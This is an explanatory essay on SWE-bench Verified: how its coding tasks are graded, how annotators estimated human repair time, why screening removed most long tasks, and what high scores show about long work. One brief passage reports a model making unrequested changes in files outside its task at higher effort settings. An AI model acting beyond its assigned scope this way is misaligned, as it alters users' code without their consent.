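# Human time estimates in SWE-bench Verified and what coding scores show about long tasks

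## The benchmark and the question about long tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks that developers and researchers have used to compare AI coding agents since August 2024. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and software grades the agent's work by running tests on it. The percentage of tasks solved became a standard figure in announcements of new AI models. Before the benchmark's release, software engineers also estimated how long each task would take an experienced engineer. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimate that such an engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks within an hour.

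### From a bug report to a hidden test

The tasks follow the usual routine of open-source programming. A project keeps its code in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every past change, and many projects host theirs on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue there, which is a public note describing the problem. Someone then writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. A unit test is a short program that checks whether one piece of the code produces the expected result. The project's maintainers review the pull request and merge it into the code if they are satisfied.

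SWE-bench gives the agent the text of an issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. The agent does not get the human-written fix, called the gold patch, or the tests that decide the result.

A coding agent is a language model working in a loop with tools, and the software that supplies the loop and the tools is its scaffold. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI on how it runs the benchmark, describes a simple scaffold. At each turn the model reasons, calls a tool and sees the output. It can run commands, view and edit files, and apply patches. Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes the repository history that postdates the issue, because that history contains the human fix. It also limits each attempt by the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) rather than by hours.

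One of the tasks in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's `kernS` function turns a formula typed as text into an algebraic expression. A user reported that it crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue consists of little more than a title, three lines of code that reproduce the crash, and the error message, which shows that the function referred to a variable named `kern` before giving it a value.

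An agent would typically start by searching the repository for the definition of `kernS`. It would run the user's three lines to reproduce the crash, then read the function to find out how Python can reach the line that uses `kern` without first running a line that sets it. It would then fix the bug by editing only that function, rerun the example to confirm that it works, and submit the changed code.

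The agent's fix is then graded by running tests. The original pull request had added a line to SymPy's own tests, requiring that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equal `2*x/(x-1)`. This test fails on the old code, because the function crashes, and passes on properly repaired code. OpenAI calls such tests FAIL_TO_PASS. An agent that suppressed the crash and returned nothing would still fail, because the test checks the answer. PASS_TO_PASS tests succeed on the old code and must still succeed after the fix, so they can detect whether an agent repaired this formula but broke another.

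A task counts as solved only if every test of both types passes, with no partial credit. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, so a ten-minute fix adds as much to the score as a five-hour one.

### Who made it, and why OpenAI wanted a cleaner version

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built the original benchmark, *SWE-bench* (2023), at Princeton University and the University of Chicago. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only those in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The codebases average 438,000 lines, while the average human fix adds or removes 33 lines, so much of the work is finding the right place to make the change.

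The best model in that first round, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out some files and the model had to write its patch from those, so it was not working as an agent in today's sense. When the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it solved 4.8%.

By August 2024 the top agents had reached 20% on SWE-bench, and OpenAI had begun to doubt the tasks themselves. Its interest came from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous capabilities in its models. One risk category in that policy was model autonomy, and a key component of its "Medium" level was the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided. If a test underestimates that ability, a company could mistake a capable model for a weak one.

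OpenAI found that SWE-bench scores understated models' abilities because some tasks were hard or impossible to solve whatever the solver's skill. In one task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reports that a function ignores one of its options and asks whether he is missing something. The hidden test passes only if the function issues a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request. The agent never sees that discussion, so it could understand the bug perfectly and still have almost no chance of passing.

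OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks for unclear issues and unfair tests, with three developers reviewing each task. The screening removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI assembled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder and published the annotations for all 1,699. Jimenez and Yang co-wrote the release. The kernS task passed cleanly. The annotators noted that the issue supplies an input that triggers the error and that the test would accept any valid solution.

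OpenAI warned that models had probably been trained on some of the tasks, since they come from public GitHub pages. It also said the benchmark covered only a narrow part of what it meant by autonomy, and it used the benchmark alongside other evaluations. Brand and Denain found that nearly half of the 500 tasks come from just one of the 12 projects, the web framework Django.

### The scores since 2024

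OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. By mid-2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 had reached 62.3%, or 70.2% with a custom scaffold. Progress then slowed, as the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting the benchmark. Scores had climbed faster again by June, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, 95% for Fable 5 and 95.5% for Mythos 5. It also listed 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covered three other versions of SWE-bench but left out Verified. In November,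 *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), from the coding-agent company Cognition, compared eight models on five benchmarks, which did not include Verified.

These figures are not strictly comparable. Some developers skipped tasks that would not run reliably on their machines. According to Epoch AI, the GPT-5 figure is based on 477 tasks and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet figure on 489. Scores also depend on the scaffold. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o scored 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another, a wider gap than the one between several of the models above. To compare models alone, the SWE-bench team runs them all in the same minimal scaffold, with only a command line. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as "Flawed", and Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, treats its rise and retirement as the most visible case of a wider problem with the figures used to market coding models.

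Still, differences in set-up alone can't explain a change this large. In under two years, the best systems went from solving a third of the tasks to nearly all of them. At 95.5%, an average run leaves 22 or 23 of the 500 tasks unsolved.

### What the percentage counts

That percentage is the share of tasks solved, and most of the tasks are short. Only 45 of the 500 are estimated to take a person more than an hour. An agent could fail all 45 and still score 91%.

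Brand and Denain wrote in June 2025 that saturating SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories on their own. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the achievable maximum that it no longer separates strong models, and scores on SWE-bench Verified have since reached that range. But the claim covers only small and medium repairs in well-known projects, each with a clear description and a definite right answer. The engineers who maintain those projects also design new features, restructure old code and work from vague requests, and some of that takes them days or weeks.

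The question is what a high score on short repairs shows, if anything, about work that would take a person many hours or days. This matters in practice because people have already used the benchmark to answer it. Analysts have combined the scores with the time estimates to calculate a 50% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person when an agent should succeed at it half the time. A developer has cited results on the longest tasks as evidence about its models' ability to work alone for several hours.

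### Human time, running time and difficulty

A "20-hour task" can mean one that would take an engineer 20 hours or one that an agent worked on for 20 hours. People also use "long" loosely to mean "hard". Evidence about human time, agent running time or difficulty is often poor evidence about the other two.

Human time is how long a person would take to complete a task. It depends on the person, since someone who wrote the code will usually finish sooner than someone who has never opened it. The SWE-bench Verified estimates are all in human time, as is the time horizon that analysts derive from them.

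Running time is how long the agent works, and it depends heavily on the machinery. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly, for a higher price. Switching it on could cut hours from a long run without making the job any smaller. The same announcement reports that the model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it out so that a computer can check every step. We can't tell from that running time how long a mathematician would take to do the same job.

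A long run is not a sign of success either. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) gave seven models 100 change requests written by practising engineers. The median number of steps per run ranged from 33 for one model to 166 for another, and it had little relation to the models' scores. Extra work can even lower a score. On FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition built from real pull requests, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored best at a medium effort setting. At higher settings it sometimes made small changes that nobody had requested in files outside the task, and the grader counts any such change as a failure. On FrontierSWE v2, a collection of 34 very large engineering and research tasks, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a single task, but the highest mean score, achieved by Fable 5.1, was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

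Difficulty is how likely a given solver is to fail. It often rises with the time a person needs, but not always. Renaming something by hand in thousands of files could take a person days but demand very little skill. The scikit-learn task needs only a small change, but it is hard because the exact wording of the warning is nearly impossible to guess.

A task that is difficult for a model may also be easy for a person. Jimenez and colleagues found that Claude 2 did considerably worse as its input got longer. When they cut the files that needed changing down to the code within 15 lines of the human edit, GPT-4's score rose from 1.3% to 3.4%, and Claude 2's from 4.8% to 5.9%. The bugs were the same, but the models had had trouble finding them among so much other code. An engineer who knows the project would have little trouble with that. Those models are long out of date, but a model's failure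 rate on a task is still not a measure of how long a person would need for it.

OpenAI distinguished time from difficulty when it described the estimates. The estimates assume an engineer who can work out the solution, and OpenAI expected typical engineers to solve fewer than 100% of the tasks in practice. An estimate of under 15 minutes therefore means that the fix is quick for someone who can find it. The annotators did not estimate how many engineers could find it.

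## What the annotators were asked and what they answered

The time labels come from one multiple-choice question near the end of a form that every annotator filled in for each task they reviewed. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* gives the form's full text. OpenAI asked for a shorter time than the whole repair takes, though a reader could easily think the labels cover everything from opening the issue to a finished change in the project.

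### The wording of the time question

OpenAI asked annotators how long an experienced software engineer would need to understand the problem in the issue, arrive at a solution and write the code. They were to assume the engineer had already had "a few hours to familiarize themselves with the codebase". Annotators picked one of four time ranges and then explained their choice in a text box.

The instructions do not define "experienced". They specify neither a number of years nor whether an engineer fixing SymPy should know algebra. Each annotator had to imagine the engineer, and probably pictured someone like themselves. OpenAI's annotators were not necessarily experts in the 12 projects, but they had time to get to know each codebase before judging its tasks.

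OpenAI's wording, which gives the imagined engineer a few hours with the codebase, suggests a capable newcomer. That may be enough time to learn where the main parts are and how to run the tests, but a maintainer also remembers why a function looks the way it does and what broke the last time somebody changed it. Brand and Denain describe the engineer as familiar with the codebase, which could also describe someone who has worked on it for ten years.

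*SPICE* (2025), by Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, offers some evidence of how far a newcomer gets in that time. Seven software engineering researchers, each with at least three years of professional experience, applied OpenAI's criteria for clear issues and fair tests to 840 tasks from a similar collection. They often needed up to two hours to get familiar with a new project, and then 20 to 40 minutes to judge each task. Even so, they disagreed most about tests in a week spent on SQLGlot, a project none of them knew deeply. *SPICE* concludes that such large-scale labelling is impractical without developers who contribute to each project.

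### What the estimate leaves out

The estimates exclude the time an engineer spends getting to know the codebase. Someone who spends three hours learning how SymPy is organised and ten minutes on a repair has done a ten-minute task by OpenAI's definition. Those three hours add little to each repair for a maintainer who fixes a bug every week, but they are most of the job for an outsider who only ever fixes one.

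The estimates cover the time until the code for the solution is written, and OpenAI's question does not mention writing tests. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a sister benchmark of JavaScript tasks whose issues often contain images, reused the four ranges and told its annotators to ignore time spent on tests.

Code review comes even later, so the estimate would not include the discussion in which scikit-learn's developers settled the wording of their deprecation warning, the wait for a reviewer, or a second round of edits after the reviewer's comments.

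If an issue was too ambiguous to solve, OpenAI also let annotators estimate the time as if somebody had already clarified the requirements, leaving the engineer to decide how to meet them. This makes little difference to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because a task was included only if all three of its annotators found the issue clear enough to attempt. It matters more when comparing the estimates with ordinary software work, where an engineer may wait days for an answer to a question about a vague request.

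The estimate also leaves out failed attempts, because it covers only the time of an engineer who succeeds. If half the engineers who tried a task gave up after an afternoon, the time they spent would not raise the estimate.

### Estimating with the solution in view

The annotators had already read the fix when they estimated how long an engineer would take to find it. OpenAI told them to begin by opening the original pull request and getting to know it and the relevant code. Before making the estimate, they also read the issue and rated its clarity, then studied the gold patch and the new tests to judge whether the tests would reject reasonable solutions.

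People who know the solution to a problem tend to overestimate how easy it was to find, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A patch encourages this because it contains only the lines the developer ended up changing, not the files they opened without changing or the explanations they tried and dropped.

*BenchChecker* (2026), a study of whether bug-fixing benchmarks can be trusted, describes a task labelled as taking under 15 minutes. The gold patch changes one line in the function `_get_timezone_name`, but a language model changed a different function, `_prepare_tzname_delta`, and failed. An engineer might not make the same mistake, but an annotator looking at the one-line patch would have had no reason to consider the other function.

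If hindsight distorts the estimates, it probably distorts some more than others. A patch shows most of the work when the main task was writing a large change, but almost none of it when the main task was finding the one line that is wrong. One would therefore expect the estimates to be too low mainly among the tasks labelled as quickest. The research organisation METR timed engineers on six tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and also found the estimates least accurate in that group.

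Hindsight can also push an estimate up. An annotator who has just read 80 changed lines may allow time for 80 lines, even if another engineer could have found a shorter fix. But annotators can correct for hindsight. Those who labelled *SWE-bench Multimodal* said that a small edit can still take a while if it has to be precise and the engineer needs a lot of context to find where it goes.

### How three answers became one label

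OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks by hand and used them to test candidate annotators. Candidates received detailed feedback and had to pass before they could start. Passing shows that a candidate's judgement resembled the engineers', but it doesn't show that the candidate's time estimates were accurate, because the engineers' labels were judgements too.

Three developers annotated each of the 1,699 tasks, so the 93 developers completed about 5,100 forms, or roughly 55 each. Oliva and colleagues estimate that the labelling took 2,265 hours, or about 27 minutes per form. Besides estimating the repair time, the annotator had to read the issue, the patch and the tests, rate them and write explanations. That left enough time to read carefully, but not to try out the longer repairs.

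For clarity and fair tests, OpenAI used the most severe of the three annotators' ratings, so a single objection was enough to remove a task. The time label is instead the answer that most annotators chose, or the median if all three chose different ranges, according to *SWE-smith* (2025). That project generates training tasks for coding agents and used the annotations to train a model that predicts difficulty.

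Because the ranges run in order from short to long, these two rules always give the middle of the three answers. If one annotator chose under 15 minutes, another chose 15 minutes to 1 hour, and the third chose over 4 hours, the label is 15 minutes to 1 hour. It would be the same if the third had chosen 1 to 4 hours. A task is labeled as taking more than an hour only if at least two of its three annotators thought it would take that long. A lone annotator who spotted a hidden difficulty could not lengthen the task's time label, although they could keep the task out of the benchmark by objecting to its tests.

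It has not been established how often the three annotators agreed about time. OpenAI released the individual answers, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), another large collection of repair tasks, confirms that they include three time estimates per task. But the studies that have measured agreement in these files looked at the other two questions. Annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, but each rating covers all their answers about a task, so it can't show how sure they were about the time.

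Agreement on those other questions was poor. Oliva and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much the annotators disagreed with how much they would have disagreed by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers treat anything below about 0.66 as poor. They found 0.41 for the fairness of the tests and give two figures for the clarity of the issue, 0.24 and 0.21. They had reduced each rating to pass or fail before comparing, so these figures reflect disagreement over pass or fail rather than over neighbouring grades. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reused the same annotations but kept only the tasks on which all annotators agreed, and then removed some evident mistakes. That left 1,076 of the 1,699 tasks for clarity and 833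 for tests.

The time question may have been easier to agree on. For *SWE-bench Multimodal*, three of the benchmark's creators each labelled the same 100 tasks with OpenAI's four time ranges. Their agreement was 0.78 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure that also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. This shows that people can use the scale consistently, but the figure shouldn't be applied to OpenAI's labels, which came from 93 people in changing groups of three. The three creators could be expected to share a view of what counts as a quick fix.

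### How the answers fell

Each range came with an example of the kind of change that belongs in it. The table lists these examples, along with each range's share of all 1,699 annotated tasks, its number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the average number of lines the gold patch changed in those tasks.

| Time label | OpenAI's example | Share of the 1,699 | Tasks in Verified | Average lines changed |
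|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | A trivial change, such as adding some assertions to a function | 24.5% | 194 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs a bit of thought | 53.3% | 261 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function, or editing several files | 19.4% | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | A very esoteric issue that needs substantial research, with more than 100 lines changed | 2.8% | 3 | not reported |

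Published counts differ slightly. OpenAI announced 196 tasks under 15 minutes and 45 over an hour, which leaves 259 in between. The 2026 SWE-bench Verified results from Vals AI, a model-testing company, list 194, 261, 42 and 3 tasks in the four time ranges, and the percentages in *SWE-bench Multimodal* match those numbers exactly. The two sets of counts therefore differ by two tasks at the 15-minute line. The cause is unclear, but the difference hardly matters because all three sources put 45 tasks over an hour. For the full set of 1,699 tasks, *SWE-smith* gives 53.5% for the range from 15 minutes to an hour, while *SWE-bench Multimodal* gives 53.3%. The lower figure is correct because it makes the percentages add up to 100% and agrees with OpenAI's statement that 77.8% of the tasks were under an hour.

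OpenAI called the 45 tasks labeled as taking over an hour the "hard" subset. In the full set, more than a fifth of the tasks, roughly 377, had labels that long. Selecting the 500 therefore reduced the share of these tasks to 9%.

The boundaries between the ranges are 15, 60 and 240 minutes, each four times the one before. The labels don't distinguish between tasks within a range, so a 16-minute task and a 55-minute task have the same label. The lowest range could include a two-minute correction. The highest has no upper limit, so a five-hour task and a two-week task would both be labelled as over 4 hours, and the label alone can't show that any task in the set would take a person more than a working day.

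### Time labels and the size of the fix

Brand and Denain compared the labels with the amount of code in the gold patches. The average number of changed lines rises from 5 in the shortest time range to 14 in the next and 50 in the 1-to-4-hour range. They present this as a sign that the labels reflect real differences between the tasks, even though METR found the estimates too low.

One of their examples is a SymPy issue labelled as under 15 minutes. The problem is easy to understand even without knowing SymPy well, and the user who reported it suggested a fix. The developers merged a slightly different one, which changed five lines. The issue is typical of its range, and an engineer who trusted the user's suggestion would have had a good start. A typical 1-to-4-hour task changes ten times as much code, and judging by OpenAI's example, the engineer has to rethink a whole function or keep several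 files consistent.

The match between time and size is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate than it looks, though. The annotators could see the patch, and OpenAI's examples describe the ranges largely by what the change looks like, such as a few assertions, a rewritten function, or more than 100 lines. An annotator who matched the patch's size to the closest example would produce the same pattern, even if size had nothing to do with how long the work takes. The rising averages show that annotators applied the scale in a sensible order, but somebody would have to time people doing the work to find out whether the ranges are accurate.

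The model from *SWE-smith* predicted the annotators' time estimates from only the issue text and the gold patch, choosing between under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to 1 hour, and over an hour. It matched the annotators on 75.3% of the tasks held back for testing, compared with about 53% for always choosing the middle range. When it was wrong, it was never off by more than one range. The experiment can't show whether the model did this well because the annotators relied heavily on the issue and the patch, or because those two texts reveal most of the effort.

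Annotators considered more than the number of lines a patch changed. In *SWE-bench Multimodal*, they placed 13 tasks in the shortest range. Twelve of those patches changed 1 to 10 lines, and the other changed 163, nearly all of them in an automatically generated file. The six tasks they put at over 4 hours had patches of 186 to 2,682 lines. Annotators later named patch size as one of the strongest signals, but they also gave lower estimates when an issue was detailed or included code to reproduce the problem. They usually considered a short edit that drew on many parts of the codebase harder than a longer one in plain JavaScript.

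OpenAI's annotators seem to have used similar discretion. OpenAI gives editing several files as an example of a 1-to-4-hour task, yet only 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are labeled as taking more than an hour. *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* (2025) counts 429 tasks whose gold patch changes a single file, which leaves 71 that change more than one. At least 26 of those 71 must therefore be labeled as taking an hour or less.

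Most of the repairs are also small. Raykar (2025), a review of coding benchmarks, reports that solutions in SWE-bench Verified have a mean length of 11 lines of code and a median of 4. A few large patches raise the mean, but half of the fixes are four lines or shorter. Only 194 tasks are labelled as under 15 minutes, so at least 50 or so of these short fixes must be in the longer time ranges, where annotators expected the engineer to spend most of the time working out what to write.

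## Why so few long tasks are in the set

When OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified, it took as many tasks labelled over an hour as it could, then filled the remaining places with a random draw from the shorter ones. It still ended up with only 45 of these long tasks because so few had survived the filtering.

### Two rounds of filtering

Jimenez and colleagues did the first round of filtering when they built the original benchmark. From 93,139 pull requests, they kept the 11,407 that had been merged, were linked to an issue and changed tests. They then ran tests on those and kept 2,294.

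These rules exclude some kinds of long work. At least one test has to fail before the change and pass after it, so SWE-bench can't use two weeks of restructuring old code if the code's behavior stays the same. The researchers also removed tasks whose tests call a function or class introduced by the fix, since a solver could hardly guess its name from the issue. This is fairer to the solver, but it can also exclude new features, which often need new functions.

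Brand and Denain argue that requiring merged changes with tests heavily favours small, isolated bugs. They cite an Amazon analysis that classifies 87% of SWE-bench Verified tasks as bug fixes and only 9% as feature requests. But we can't calculate how much this requirement skewed the set toward shorter tasks, because OpenAI's time estimates cover only tasks that had already met it.

In the second round, OpenAI screened 1,699 of those tasks. Annotators scored the issue and the tests from 0 to 3, and a single score of 2 or more removed a task. A 2 for the tests meant that some perfectly reasonable solutions might fail them. An annotator could also remove a task by reporting any other major problem.

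Annotators objected to the issue in 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. Since 68.3% of the tasks failed overall, annotators must have objected to both in at least 31%. OpenAI acknowledged that such a strict rule would discard some good tasks, but accepted this to be more confident in the rest.

### How many long tasks survived

OpenAI did not publish a survival rate for long tasks, but its figures are enough to derive one. Tasks labelled over an hour made up 22.2% of the 1,699, or about 377, and 45 of them passed:

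45 ÷ 377 ≈ 12%

About 539 tasks passed in total (31.7% of 1,699). Subtracting the 45 long ones leaves about 494 shorter tasks, out of some 1,322:

494 ÷ 1,322 ≈ 37%

A shorter task was therefore about three times as likely to pass. The same calculation can be done for each time range from the label shares that *SWE-bench Multimodal* gives for the 1,699 tasks and the counts for the final 500. The numbers of short tasks that passed are estimates, because OpenAI's random draw left out about 39 of those tasks.

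| Time label | Annotated (approx.) | Passed the screening | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 416 | about 211 | 51% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 906 | about 283 | 31% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 330 | 42 | 13% |
| Over 4 hours | 48 | 3 | 6% |

The share of tasks that passed screening falls with each increase in length. The last drop is based on three tasks and could be chance, but the gap between 37% for shorter tasks and 12% for long ones is far too large to be chance. If long tasks had passed as often as shorter ones, OpenAI would have had about 141 of them. Its preference for long tasks made little difference, since a random draw of 500 from the 539 tasks that passed would have included about 42 long ones.

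### Why longer tasks fail more often

A short repair often has only one sensible result. In the `kernS` task from SymPy, the formula has a correct value, and any fix that produces it passes. A longer change involves more decisions, such as what to call a new function or what to return when the input is invalid. The issue rarely specifies all of these, and the hidden tests may depend on any of them.

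A solution must pass every test, so one unstated requirement can make a good solution fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each decision in a task independently carried a 10% risk of this. A task with two decisions would then be fair 81% of the time, and a task with ten decisions 35% of the time. Real decisions aren't independent, but the risk still grows with the number of decisions.

Two tasks that the screening missed show how this happens. In one, from the code checker pylint, a user asks for Python's type hints to appear in generated diagrams. The original fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. OpenAI audited the benchmark in 2026 and found that many valid solutions fail with an import error as a result. The other task comes from a SymPy pull request that fixed three problems in one function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests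 check all three. A large pull request has more room for changes that the tests check but the task doesn't describe.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit from July 2026, attributes the problem to how open-source projects work. Maintainers and contributors often agree on a change through long discussions, then write tests for that specific version. For longer changes, more of the information a solver needs is likely to be in the discussion rather than the issue.

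OpenAI's strict rule, which kept a task only if none of its three annotators objected, then widened the gap. Overall, 37% of the shorter tasks and 12% of the long ones survived. If the annotators had judged independently, each would have passed about 72% of the shorter tasks and 49% of the long ones, a ratio of about 1.5. Requiring all three to pass a task raises that ratio to about 3. These pass rates are only rough, because annotators probably tended to object to the same tasks.

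Part of the link may exist because poor descriptions make tasks look longer. Detailed issues drew lower time estimates in *SWE-bench Multimodal*, so some of OpenAI's 377 long tasks may have been labeled long because their issues were vague.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern persists among tasks whose issues all three annotators found clear. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two language models the issue and the tests, but not the gold patch, for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and asked whether the tests would reject a reasonable fix. The answer from both models was yes for 13% of the tasks labelled under 15 minutes, 25% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 58% (26 of 45) of those over an hour.

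On tasks that earlier evidence had already shown to be fair or unfair, the two models caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. The researchers also had a model loosen the suspect tests, and 61% of the 2,186 failed solutions they regraded then passed. Some of those could still be wrong, since a looser test checks less. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither of the two models had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed too.

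### Removing impossible tasks or hard ones

SWE-bench Lite is a 300-task subset of the original benchmark, filtered partly by the size of the fix. It excludes every task whose fix edits more than one file, changes more than three separate blocks of code, or creates or deletes a file. It also excludes tasks with issues of fewer than 40 words or tests that check error messages. Tasks labeled as taking over an hour make up under 10% of Lite, compared with 22.2% of the original, so the time labels don't support the SWE-bench page's description of Lite as preserving the original's range of difficulty. OpenAI describes Lite as a selection that made the benchmark easier.

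SWE-bench Verified has a similarly low share of long tasks, but OpenAI argues that this came from removing tasks that nobody could fairly be expected to solve. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified, and a shift towards shorter tasks could explain part of that. OpenAI therefore compared the average scores of several scaffolds within each time range. If the screening had only swapped long tasks for short ones, scores within a range would have stayed the same, as they did between the original and Lite. But they rose, most clearly in the two shortest ranges, which contain the most tasks. OpenAI took this as a sign that it had removed impossible tasks of every length.

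This is good evidence that the higher score did not come only from an easier mix. But a comparison within time ranges ignores how many tasks each range contains, so it can't show that the set represents long work. Scores within a range would also rise if the screening had removed hard but fair tasks, such as a vague issue that a maintainer would have understood. Brand and Denain think some of the discarded issues might have been solvable with more context.

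"Impossible" also describes the benchmark's format more than the work. Each of the roughly 332 long tasks OpenAI dropped came with a merged fix, so people had completed all of them. An engineer on the project could have asked the issue's reporter what they meant or agreed on a design with the maintainers. A model taking the benchmark can't ask questions, and the tests can reject a design that the maintainers might have accepted.

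OpenAI had good reason to drop tasks that it could not grade fairly, and the result is a reasonably fair test of short, clearly described repairs. Even among these, Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 91 of the 455 tasks. The set provides very little evidence about longer work. Only three tasks are labelled over 4 hours, so solving one more of them raises the score in that range by 33 percentage points.

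### Later benchmarks built from pull requests

Several later collections of repair tasks limit length even more directly. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) applies Lite's filters to its own tasks to produce a subset of 230. *SWE-rebench* (2025) evaluates agents on tasks whose fixes change at most three files and contain at most 500 words, and it excludes tasks that a language model rates as highly difficult. *SWE-rebench V2* has a rule much like OpenAI's, except that the three judges are AI models and all must find the issue clear.

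Screening based on OpenAI's guidelines can remove far fewer than two thirds of the tasks. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven programming languages, removed only about a third, keeping 1,632 of 2,456. Many of its fixes are large. Those for the 397 tasks from GitHub's command-line tool change an average of 104 lines across about four files. *Multi-SWE-bench* used two annotators and a cross-review, which may have been more lenient than letting any one of three annotators veto a task, so the higher survival rate doesn't show that its tests are fairer.

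Another option is to repair unfair tasks. SWE-bench Pro, a successor meant to contain longer tasks, adds human-written requirements to each issue and lists the functions and classes that the tests expect. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) explains that its more complex problems needed these additions to resolve ambiguity. *SWE-Touch* (2026) puts the average SWE-bench Pro fix at 361 lines in 5.4 files, compared with 13 lines in 1.2 files for SWE-bench Verified.

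Unfair tests remained common even with the added requirements. In its July audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged 35% of the public tasks, compared with 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks. In 141 of these, the main problem was that the tests required something the instructions never stated. The team fixed 119 of the 141 by changing the task, usually by adding a little to the instructions, and dropped the other 22. They kept 642 tasks, or 88%, but 23 engineers had to spend 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged, about two hours per task. When they rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer had to solve it from the new text alone.

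Repairs often fail, too. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym and judged that the tests rejected a reasonable alternative fix in 1,091 of them. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed its checks, which required that the added text not give away the solution. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, repaired its tasks and favoured difficult ones, mostly leaving out those a model solved in all three attempts. It still had to drop 35 of 237 candidates during the final audit.

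Repairing long tasks by adding requirements can keep them in a benchmark, but each added requirement settles a decision that an engineer would otherwise have had to make or discuss with colleagues. Dan and colleagues limited this by stating what the code must do without describing how the original fix did it. A repaired task may still take a person hours, but they will spend less of that time working out what to build.

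## Estimated time, measured time and whose time it is

The time labels on SWE-bench Verified are estimates by people who had already read the solution, and researchers have timed engineers on very few of the tasks. METR timed engineers on six of them for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Most of the tasks labeled as quick took far longer than estimated, while the two labeled as longer took about as long as estimated.

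### Six tasks on the clock

METR drew four tasks at random from those labelled under 15 minutes and picked two labelled 1 to 4 hours. It gave them to contract baseliners, skilled engineers who are paid to do timed tasks and usually haven't seen the codebase before. The first four tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, and the other two took between 2 and 3 hours each. METR mentions seven attempts but reports times for only six.

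Only the 8-minute repair finished within its range. Two of the others ran past an hour, so by the clock they would belong among the benchmark's "hard" tasks. METR summarises the four times with a geometric mean, which averages ratios rather than differences and so keeps one slow attempt from dominating:

(8 × 26 × 67 × 84)^(1/4) ≈ 32.9 minutes

The six tasks METR timed are 1.2% of the benchmark. None of them is from the group labelled 15 minutes to 1 hour, which makes up more than half of the benchmark, or from the group labelled over 4 hours. Times for the four tasks labelled under 15 minutes vary so much that a standard 95% confidence interval for their geometric mean runs from about 6 minutes to 3 hours, so the typical time could still be below 15 minutes. With roughly one engineer per task, it is also impossible to tell a slow engineer from a long task. Brand and Denain cite the result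 as a sign that the labels are too optimistic, but add that the sample is too small for strong conclusions and that METR does not specify how well the engineers knew the repositories.

We can still conclude from the check that overruns by outsiders are probably common, even if we can't tell how large they usually are. If only one baseliner in ten overran a 15-minute label, three or more overruns in four attempts would happen about 0.4% of the time.

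### Low estimates or a different engineer

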